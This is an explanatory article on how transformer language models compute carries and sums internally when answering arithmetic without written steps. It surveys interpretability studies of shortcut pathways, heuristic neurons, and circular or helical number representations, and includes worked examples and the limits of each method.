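# How transformers hold intermediate results when they add and multiply without written steps

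## The quantities in multi-digit arithmetic, and how they are looked for in a network

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, can add or multiply by writing out its working as text before the answer, or by giving the answer immediately. When it answers immediately, the carries and column sums of school arithmetic do not appear in the text. If the model computes them at all, it does so in the numbers that pass through its layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have looked for them there. Arithmetic suits this search unusually well because the correct value of every intermediate result is known.

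### One run of the network

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or digits. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already held at each position. Both parts add their output to the vector. The vector after any layer therefore equals the starting code plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). All these internal numbers are called activations.

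A forward pass is one run through the layers, and it produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. In ordinary language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "36+59=" the vector at "3" cannot contain any information about 59, while the vector at "=" can draw on every digit.

When a model writes down a carry, the carry becomes a token that later passes can read. Without written steps, the model can compute intermediate results in only two places. It can compute them in the layers of the pass that produces the answer token, or at earlier positions, where the network may have computed something in advance and stored it in vectors that attention can read later.

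### Columns, carries and digit products

For input numbers a and b, a_k and b_k are the digits in column k, counting from the right and starting at 0. If a = 36, then a_0 = 6 and a_1 = 3. When a and b are added, the column sum is s_k = a_k + b_k.

In a multiplication the basic quantity is the digit product a_i × b_j, one digit of each factor. It belongs to column i + j, because tens times tens make hundreds. The column sum s_k is then the sum of all digit products with i + j = k. From here on, both operations follow the same three rules:

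- column total: t_k = s_k + r_(k−1), the column sum plus the carry that comes in from the right, with r_(−1) = 0
- answer digit: c_k = t_k mod 10, the last digit of the column total
- carry: r_k = ⌊t_k / 10⌋, whatever remains of the column total once its last digit is gone

Two examples, 36+59 and 47×86:

| Problem | k | Column sum s_k | Carry in r_(k−1) | Column total t_k | Answer digit c_k | Carry out r_k |
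|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 0 | 6+9 = 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| | 1 | 3+5 = 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 47×86 | 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| | 1 | 4×6 + 7×8 = 24+56 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| | 2 | 4×8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| | 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the answer digits from the bottom up gives 95 and 4042.

The symbols s_k, r_k and c_k come from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* by Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), who write ĉ_k for the column total. They also call digit products "partial products", a term that in schools means a whole row of long multiplication, such as 47×6 = 282 or 47×80 = 3760. The distinction matters because a network could compute one without the other.

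Multiplication is harder than addition because its carries can be larger and each answer digit can depend on many digit products. When a model adds two numbers, a column total never exceeds 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. In 9999×9999, the digit products in column 3 sum to 324, the incoming carry raises the total to 350, and the outgoing carry is 35. The answer digit c_k also depends on every digit product with i + j ≤ k, so for two four-digit factors, c_3 depends on ten of the sixteen digit products. Bai and colleagues point out that the column total t_k summarizes all of this. Its last digit is the answer digit and the rest is the carry, so a network that holds t_k needs nothing else from the columns below. This makes t_k a natural quantity to look for, but a network need not use the school method, and a model that gets 95 right may never have formed the number 15.

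### How the number is cut up, and which end comes first

Two design choices change what a single forward pass has to do.

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models among those that use one token per digit. Newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models give every number of up to three digits its own token. To add 347 and 231, a model that tokenizes like Llama 3 must work out all three digits of 578 in a single pass, because the answer is one token. A digit-by-digit model produces 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, and each pass can read the digits already written.

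A tokenizer that splits long numbers from the left turns 1234 into 123 and 4, so the pieces of two numbers of different lengths don't line up by column. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, and found that inserting commas to force splits from the right improved the models' arithmetic a good deal. The improvement was smaller for larger models.

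Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effects of input and output tokens. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with the answer's lowest digit first, and tested which answer digits they could read from the residual stream at the "=" sign. In models that write one digit per token, only the units digit was readable, and the other two stayed near chance. In models that write the whole answer as one token, all three digits became readable by the last layer. How the input was tokenized made little difference. So a search for the tens digit at "=" can succeed in one model and fail in another even if both add equally well.

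The other choice is digit order. Ordinary text puts the highest digit first, but carries move from the lowest digit up, so a model must account for the carries before it has written any of the lower digits. To write the 9 of 95, it must already have accounted for 6+9 passing ten. In 47×86, the thousands digit depends on a single unit of the carry into column 2. That column has the sum 32, and the incoming carry of 8 makes it 40. A carry of 7 would have made it 39, and the answer would have begun with a 3.

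Many researchers who train small models reverse the order of the digits, so that the lowest comes first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) explains that each digit of a sum then depends only on two input digits and one carry. The carry still never appears as text, so the activations have to supply it at every step.

Baeumel and colleagues repeated their experiment with the highest digit first. In the models that write digit by digit, the second answer digit was now partly readable at "=", before the model had written anything. Probe accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.29 where the inputs were also split into single digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 where each input was one token. Training never rewards the model for having the second digit at that point. Their explanation, which is likely correct, is that the model cannot get the first digit right without working out something about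 the lower columns.

Models do not necessarily learn digits in the order they write them. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports small transformers that learned four-number addition from the highest digit down, regardless of output order.

### What it means to find an intermediate result

"The model represents the carry" can mean several things, and much apparent disagreement comes from treating them as the same, so three questions need separate answers.

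When a network adds 36 and 59, it might encode the carry of 1, the ones-column sum of 15, or only a rough estimate that the total is in the nineties. These quantities occur together so often that researchers can easily mistake one for another.

A network might represent a quantity as a position along one direction of the vector, with larger values further along. It might also use a circle with ten points, one for each digit. For a sum of 15, the circle would represent the last digit, 5, but not the carry.

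An intermediate result may exist only at the "=" token or at the answer token that needs it, or it may already be present at one of the input digits.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity off the activations. The simplest kind is a linear regression. Researchers collect the vector h at some position for thousands of problems and find weights w such that w·h comes close to, say, t_2. If the probe works on problems it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read, but the network may not use it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, then swapped the activations of two people along the direction each probe had found. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error in the model's predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap.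 A probe with a penalty on large weights reduced it to 7.1. The ordinary probe failed because least squares gives each independent direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance, so directions that hardly vary, and that the network may ignore, can end up with very large weights.

In arithmetic, a linear probe can recover a column sum that the network never computed. If a vector encodes two digits linearly, each along its own direction, the probe can add them itself. It can also detect a units carry, since that only requires checking whether the two digits add up to more than nine. A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the quantity may be there in a form that the probe cannot read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this in image models that count objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the count, though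 probes recovered little from those activations.

### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a quantity it represents. Researchers save the model's activations on one prompt, then run it on a similar prompt, overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one, and see how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, did this with groups of MLP neurons, each group responding to one digit position. They ran 347+231 (answer 578) and overwrote the units group with its values from 261+512 (answer 773). The model answered 573, taking the last digit from the second sum and the other digits from the first. In Llama 3 8B, over 200 pairs of sums without carries, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens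 and 68.5% for hundreds.

Copying an activation from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is enough to produce the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs the activation, but a backup component can hide a real effect by taking over when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. For example, 36+59 = 95 can be patched with activations from 35+50 = 85. The tens digits of the inputs match and both answers end in 5, but only the first sum has a carry. An activation that turns 95 into 85 could hold the carry or an estimate of the total, since the total is also ten smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts such correlated variables among the main risks of the method, along with hidden states that the network would never reach by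 itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the further risk that a patch to part of a vector can work through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph requires less of a guess about what to look for than probes and patches do. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the model's MLPs that consists of up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token position. A feature is a unit that responds to something a person can describe, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed so that the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, which the graph shows as arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes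 and loses some 20% of the behaviour explained. They then push features to the opposite of their normal value in the real model and check whether the output shifts as expected from the arrows.

Unlike the other two methods, this one produces a hypothesis about a whole chain of steps, but only for one prompt. The substitute may also reach the same activations by a different route from the model's own, and "error nodes" stand in for whatever it fails to reproduce. The fixed attention patterns are the most important limit for arithmetic, because a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention took it from those positions. This omission may matter little for a short sum, but it could matter a great deal for multiplication, where much of the work is picking out the right pairs of digits.

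### The main views

Researchers using these methods have described several ways that transformers do arithmetic without written steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe parallel shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which combine an estimate of the sum's size with its exact last digit to give 95. Another view is that models hold numbers as angles on circles and add them by rotation. A third is that they represent carries much as the school method does. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found small two-layer networks in which the first layer mostly adds the digits and the second works out where a carry is due and applies it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because rotation concerns how a network represents quantities and a carry is one of the quantities it might represent, so one network could have both.

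Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model to multiply using written steps that they gradually removed. The model learned to store digit products at earlier tokens and retrieve them when computing the answer digits that depend on them. It solved every four-digit by four-digit test problem. A model of the same size trained without written steps solved fewer than 1%, and their probes read the column totals from it far less accurately.

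## The view that a sum comes from an estimate and a last-digit lookup side by side

The view that transformers add by using parallel shortcuts rests mainly on one sum. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers sums of this size without mistakes. They also studied a small 18-layer research model, which got 98.6% of such sums right and had similar but less precise features.

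Addition let the researchers check exactly what each feature responds to. They usually infer this from samples of text in which the feature is active, which is easy to get wrong. For addition, they ran all 10,000 prompts in which both numbers lie between 0 and 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" token on a 100×100 grid. A feature that tracks the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because a+b stays constant along a diagonal. One that depends on the last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. The plots exposed several wrong labels. For example, from text samples alone, the researchers had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

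### From 36 and 59 to 95

The graph starts with features that describe each number by its last digit, its exact value and its rough size. From there, information takes three paths towards the answer. The ones-digit pathway is exact about the last digit and ignores everything else. The other two estimate the size of the sum, one with low precision and one with moderate precision. The main features look like this, where an underscore stands for any digits and "~" means "about":

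| Pathway | Input features | Lookup-table feature | Sum feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit | ends in 6; ends in 9 | _6 + _9 | sum = _5 |
| Magnitude | ~30; ~59 | ~36 + ~60 | sum ~92 |

The lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" works like one entry in a memorized addition table. It fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates "sum = _5". On the magnitude pathway, the number in a feature's label stands for a rough band of values, so 36 can activate a feature labelled "~30".

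The pathways then meet at "sum = _95", a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95. Both "sum = _5" and "sum ~92" feed this feature, which raises the score of the output token "95". Neither the column sum 15 nor the carry of 1 appears in the chain.

### Why the model can do without a carry

Numbers that end in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, are ten apart. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so 95 is the nearest candidate. For any sum, the nearest candidate is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, because every other number with the right last digit is then more than 5 away from the estimate.

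The estimate replaces the carry used in the school method, and it has to be fairly accurate. Suppose the model had only the tens digits. Thirty-something plus fifty-something is between 80 and 98, with a midpoint of 89. The nearest number to 89 that ends in 5 is 85, which is also the answer a pupil would get by forgetting to carry. So the model must represent each number more precisely than its tens digit. Rounding both to the nearest multiple of five would be just enough, since each would then be off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4.

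Each pathway raises the scores of all the answers that fit it, and no separate step picks the nearest candidate. The ones-digit pathway raises the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on, the magnitude pathway raises those of a band of numbers in the low nineties, and both raise the score of 95.

### Why lookup features come in between

Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that neither a standard neuron nor a feature in their replacement model can compute a property such as "sum = 5" directly from the two numbers.

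Both work by adding up their inputs and firing if the total passes a threshold. If the inputs come separately from two numbers x and y, the total before the threshold has the form

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u(x) is what the first number contributes, v(y) is what the second contributes, and c is a constant that sets the threshold at zero. For any four numbers it follows that

p(x, y) + p(z, w) = p(x, w) + p(z, y)

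because both sides contain the same terms, u(x) + u(z) + v(y) + v(w) + 2c. If the feature fires for x+y and for z+w, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. A feature for "sum = 5" should fire for 1+4 and for 2+3. It would then also have to fire for 1+3 or for 2+4, and neither makes 5. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint.

Lookup-table features satisfy the constraint because they set one condition on each number. If 36+59 and 46+29 both activate "_6 + _9", then so do 36+29 and 46+59. A later layer can then build "sum = _5" by adding up the features for the ten digit pairs that produce a final 5, from 0+5 and 1+4 to 9+6.

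The magnitude pathway needs lookups for the same reason. A single feature could detect "sum above 90" directly, since larger numbers push its total higher. It could not detect sums near 92 this way, because a feature that fired for both 36+59 and 59+36 would also have to fire for 36+36, which is 72, or for 59+59, which is 118. Features such as "~36 + ~60" avoid the problem by covering only part of the diagonal band of input pairs with sums near 92.

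### Suppressing one pathway at a time

The researchers then tested the graph in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the rest of the ones-digit pathway also weakened, while the magnitude pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The last digit matches that of 9+9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

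Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs had the reverse effect, weakening the low-precision lookups and "sum ~92" but leaving the ones-digit pathway unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "_6 + _9" lookup, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. That fits the arithmetic well, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate this precise can pick out one of them.

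The answer 98 fits less well. If the model took the number ending in 8 that is closest to 92, it would answer 88, which is 4 away, not 98, which is 6 away. Something besides "sum ~92" must keep the answer in the nineties. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to other magnitude signals, and they found features for numbers that begin with a 9. An estimate plus a last digit is therefore a simplification of what the model does, though it clearly carries the two kinds of information separately.

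One sum could be a special case, so the researchers also looked at connections that do not depend on the prompt. For every pair of features, they can calculate a fixed weight that measures how strongly the output of one lines up with the input of the other. These weights are hard to interpret across the whole model because millions of features share the same residual stream, and even pairs that never fire together can have a large weight. The researchers therefore kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the input numbers fed lookup-table features, which fed sum features. For example, a feature for numbers ending in 5 received input from both the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last few layers.

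### The same pieces in other models

Much of this had already turned up elsewhere. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual MLP neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all open models from 2021 to 2024. They patched the neurons one at a time to find out which ones affect the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the second half of the network. That makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic operations. When they compared these neurons with a list of simple rules, 91% matched at least one. The rules fall into five types:

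- range: a number or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180
- modulo: a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example because it is even
- pattern: the digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place
- identical operands: both numbers are the same
- multi-result: the answer is one of two to four unrelated values (division only)

For 226−68, a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of 158, as do many other neurons whose rules the problem satisfies. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

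The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand after looking at the neurons, included many variants, and counted an overlap of 60% as a match. The knockout experiments are better evidence. Removing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on problems that did not fit. The researchers then removed, for each problem, neurons whose rules that problem satisfies. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered it much less.

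They also asked why the models sometimes fail. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer.

Ameisen and colleagues see their result as a step from a bag of heuristics to a graph of heuristics, since they could trace how the pieces connect. Nikankin and colleagues take such a bag as evidence that models have no robust algorithm for arithmetic. For short sums that conclusion seems too strong, because an estimate that is off by less than 5, combined with an exact last digit, always gives the right answer.

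Lookup features may be less necessary in Llama 3 than in Haiku's replacement model. As Nikankin and colleagues describe, each Llama 3 neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and the parallelogram constraint does not hold for such a product. If the network stores numbers along a line, one neuron could compute something close to (s − 4.5)(5.5 − s), where s is the sum. The product is positive at 5 and negative at every other whole number, so the neuron could detect a sum of 5 in a single step.

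*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for Haiku's addition features among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all sums of numbers from 0 to 99. It reports one neuron that follows the last digit of the sum and another that follows the tens digit. To get the tens digit of 36+59 right, which is 9 rather than 8, the model has to account for the carry. It could do so with an explicit carry or by combining a sufficiently good estimate of the sum with the last digit, and the tens-digit neuron alone doesn't show which.

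### Addition that does not look like addition

Lookup features can also be active outside prompts of the form "a+b=", which makes them more important. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to the Haiku study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) searched ordinary text for places where "_6 + _9" is active. One was a table of astronomical observations. A measurement began at minute 6, the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model was about to predict that this one ended at minute 45. Another was a spreadsheet column of costs that rose by roughly $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

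The oddest case was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for this prediction contained five features also seen in plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the lookup supplies the last digit. They do not know what makes the model add here or how it selects the numbers.

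The output of a lookup can also serve as an intermediate result. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4+5 make the model more likely to write 9. Other features detect that the expression continues with a multiplication, and when these are active, the 4+5 features also activate later features that use the unwritten 9 to get 27.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this kind of reuse more systematically. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Accuracy varied a good deal with the format, and Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that scored highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top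 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

For addition and subtraction, the model performed nearly as well when the researchers left the shared neurons intact and replaced the activity of the other late-layer neurons with its average. This required more neurons than the core overlap, selected from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Removing the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

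The researchers then took calculations that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every format and that failures come from the circuit's state.

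The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to accept because the transplant may simply copy over a finished answer. In Llama 3 8B, a probe can usually read the answer from the last token by layer 19, and the researchers copied neurons from layer 16 onwards. A successful transplant shows that the later layers can read the answer from these neurons in either format, but it gives little evidence about why the model failed to compute the answer itself.

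The shared neurons also don't always play the same role. For addition, 54% fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Partial agreement was much higher. So the neurons carry over from one format to another better than the rule families researchers assign them to.

### What the model says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95. Its response described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They made a new attribution graph for the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

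Their explanation is that the two abilities come from different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing required the resulting method to match the explanation. This is plausible, and the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's description of its own arithmetic as evidence about its activations. However, a carry could still exist in the part of the computation missing from the graph.

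### How much the graph leaves out

Attention patterns stay frozen in both the graphs and the interventions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their graphs nearly useless for some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and say they chose cases where attention is not central.

For a short sum, this defence holds up fairly well. Attention only has to bring the two numbers and the plus sign to the "=" token. Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that do this in Llama 3 8B, each copying one of the three tokens. Six heads in total were enough to reproduce 97% of the model's performance on addition. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%, so freezing the attention patterns could hide more of the computation in that case. Some tools now trace attention too, including one from OpenMOSS that appears on Neuronpedia, a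 website for interpretability tools.

The replacement model is a more serious concern. Ameisen and colleagues report that their best one predicts the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. They measured this on the 18-layer model, using ordinary text and excluding tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so it does not mean the replacement gets half of all sums wrong. For Haiku, they report a reconstruction error of about 22%.

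They reply that the error nodes make each graph reproduce the original output exactly, and that interventions in the real model test whether it reaches that output by the same route. On a sample of 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse over many layers.

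Some successful interventions are weak evidence too. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the method calculates those links from the same weights. Changes to the final answer are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight, so the answers 98 and 91 are the best evidence for two separate pathways in Haiku. The neurons found in Llama are also useful evidence, because researchers found them without a replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside test of the method, also found that it identifies real structure, but saw hints that a sparse replacement may divide up a computation differently from the original.

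Much also depends on how the features are labelled. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic labelling system and applies it to about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers. The labels named digits, plus signs and years, and almost none named a step of arithmetic, yet they scored well on standard automatic measures of quality. The paper attributes this to labels that are too coarse to reveal the two pathways. Another possible reason is that the model does not have to produce the last digit yet, since its next token in both of the printed graphs is only the first digit of the answer (5 for 114+405 and 1 for 60+90).

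### Longer numbers

The Haiku study used numbers below 100, and both Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues kept only problems whose answer fits in one token. These limits matter because the shortcut determines all the digits together. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit might work differently.

A model that writes one digit at a time, highest first, must begin the answer to 36+53 with an 8 and the answer to 36+54 with a 9, since the sums are 89 and 90. An estimate that may be off by 4 is too imprecise to distinguish the two. The model could still use the shortcut, but it would have to work out the last digit before writing the first and hold it until it was needed.

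Some evidence suggests that models treat digits separately even when they write several at once. The single-digit swaps that Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues made in Llama 3 8B seem to fit a model that works on individual columns better than one that estimates the whole sum, although columns do not interact when there are no carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of multi-digit addition in the same model, cites Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal position and used them to explain why models often get a single digit wrong.

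Numbers that take up several tokens pose a further problem. In 36,700+59,800, a model that writes the answer in groups of up to three digits starts with the thousands. The lookup "_6 + _9" again gives a final 5 for this group, and 36+59 is again 95. But 700+800 is 1,500, so the answer is 96,500 and the first group should be 96. The estimate cannot correct this, because the lookup gives the wrong last digit. The model must also compute the carry from the lower group, which depends on whether that group's sum reaches 1,000.

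## The view that numbers are added as rotations

The shortcut view describes features such as "ends in 6" and "sum ~92", but it doesn't explain how a network stores the numbers these features respond to. The network seems to store them partly as angles. On a clock face, five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the angles add up and a full turn brings the hand back to the same position. Several groups have found that language models place numbers on circles like this, and some argue that the models add by combining the angles.

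### 36 and 59 as angles

On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. A network can store this angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, which researchers call Fourier features. For two-digit sums, four periods matter most. The table leaves out full turns:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
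| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The period-100 circle would be enough by itself if the network could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 2° can turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so the last digit is still correct after an error of 15°, but 85 and 95 fall at the same point. Using both circles requires much less precision. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-100 circle is then needed only to distinguish numbers that share that digit, such as 85 and 95. These are 36° apart on the period-100 circle, so an error of 15° does no harm there either.

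The last digit already determines a number's position on the period-2 and period-5 circles, but these circles help to separate close numbers. For example, 94 and 95 are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. All four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 are at the same point on every circle. To distinguish them, the network needs a term that grows with the number.

A network that adds numbers as angles doesn't need a separate carry step. On the period-10 circle, 6 plus 9 goes past a full turn of 10 and lands on 5. On the period-100 circle, that 10 moves the sum from the eighties into the nineties.

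### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles and the growing term in one formula. They model the residual stream at the token of a number a as

h_a = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix that they fit to the activations. With a single circle, the points would wind around a straight line like a corkscrew, so they call the whole structure a helix.

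The researchers tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with simple MLPs. After its first layer, the vectors for the numbers up to about 360 showed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. However, the researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. The peak at 2 vanished when they added a single number to the sample, and they included a period of 100 partly because the number system is decimal.

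Patching provides better evidence. If the model uses the helix, replacing the vector at 21 in 21+59 with the fitted helix's vector for 36 should raise the score of 95. Over 100 such replacements, the target answer's score rose by an average of 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when the researchers used the model's real vector. The circles without the growing term achieved 6.83, a summary using the nine directions in which the vectors vary most achieved 6.13, and a polynomial achieved 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit and failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers, so its success isn't merely due to having many terms.

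The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J stores numbers. The nine-direction summary did better than the helix for multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model might use circles instead of placing numbers along a line because circles protect against noise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers that explained 99.7% of the variance along it, then added numbers by adding points on the line. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

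### The Clock algorithm, and its missing step

Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition works by adding angles, and others later named the method the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three of their language models use it. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they describe four steps:

1. The two number tokens each hold a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
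3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few late heads turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the effect of all heads. Eleven of them mainly bring in the two inputs, five output the sum, and four do some of both. The MLPs matter more. Eleven of them accounted for 95% of the effect of all 28. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum alone described the last token better than a general 27-dimensional summary.

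When the researchers replaced all but about 1% of the neurons with their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems. The input to each remaining neuron rises and falls periodically with a, b or a+b. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

What remains unexplained is how the MLPs perform the third step. The obvious way to add two angles α and β is the identity

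cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

but this requires multiplying quantities from the two numbers, which a single neuron in GPT-J cannot do. Many neurons together can approximate a product, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate such a computation. They also found that the helix for the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B, and suspect that its gated MLPs, which can multiply, allow other methods. The evidence that GPT-J holds the sum as a helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gets there by rotating anything.

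GPT-J's mistakes fit the circular code well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. A simple calculation shows why errors of ten are likely. Suppose the correct answer is 95 and each of the four circles, with period T, adds cos(2π(n − 95)/T) to the score of a candidate answer n. Then 95 scores 4 in total, 85 and 105 score 3.81, and 94 and 96 score only 1.12.

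Answers that were ten too low were not more common when the last digits added up to ten or more and required a carry, which suggests that missed carries did not cause these errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the errors arise when the answer is read from the helix.

### Earlier evidence for circles

The division of labour between long and short periods was already known from an older model. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it was right 99.7% of the time. They then removed either the long periods or the short ones, roughly those up to 10, from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. Accuracy changed as follows:

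| Filtered part | Without long periods | Without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

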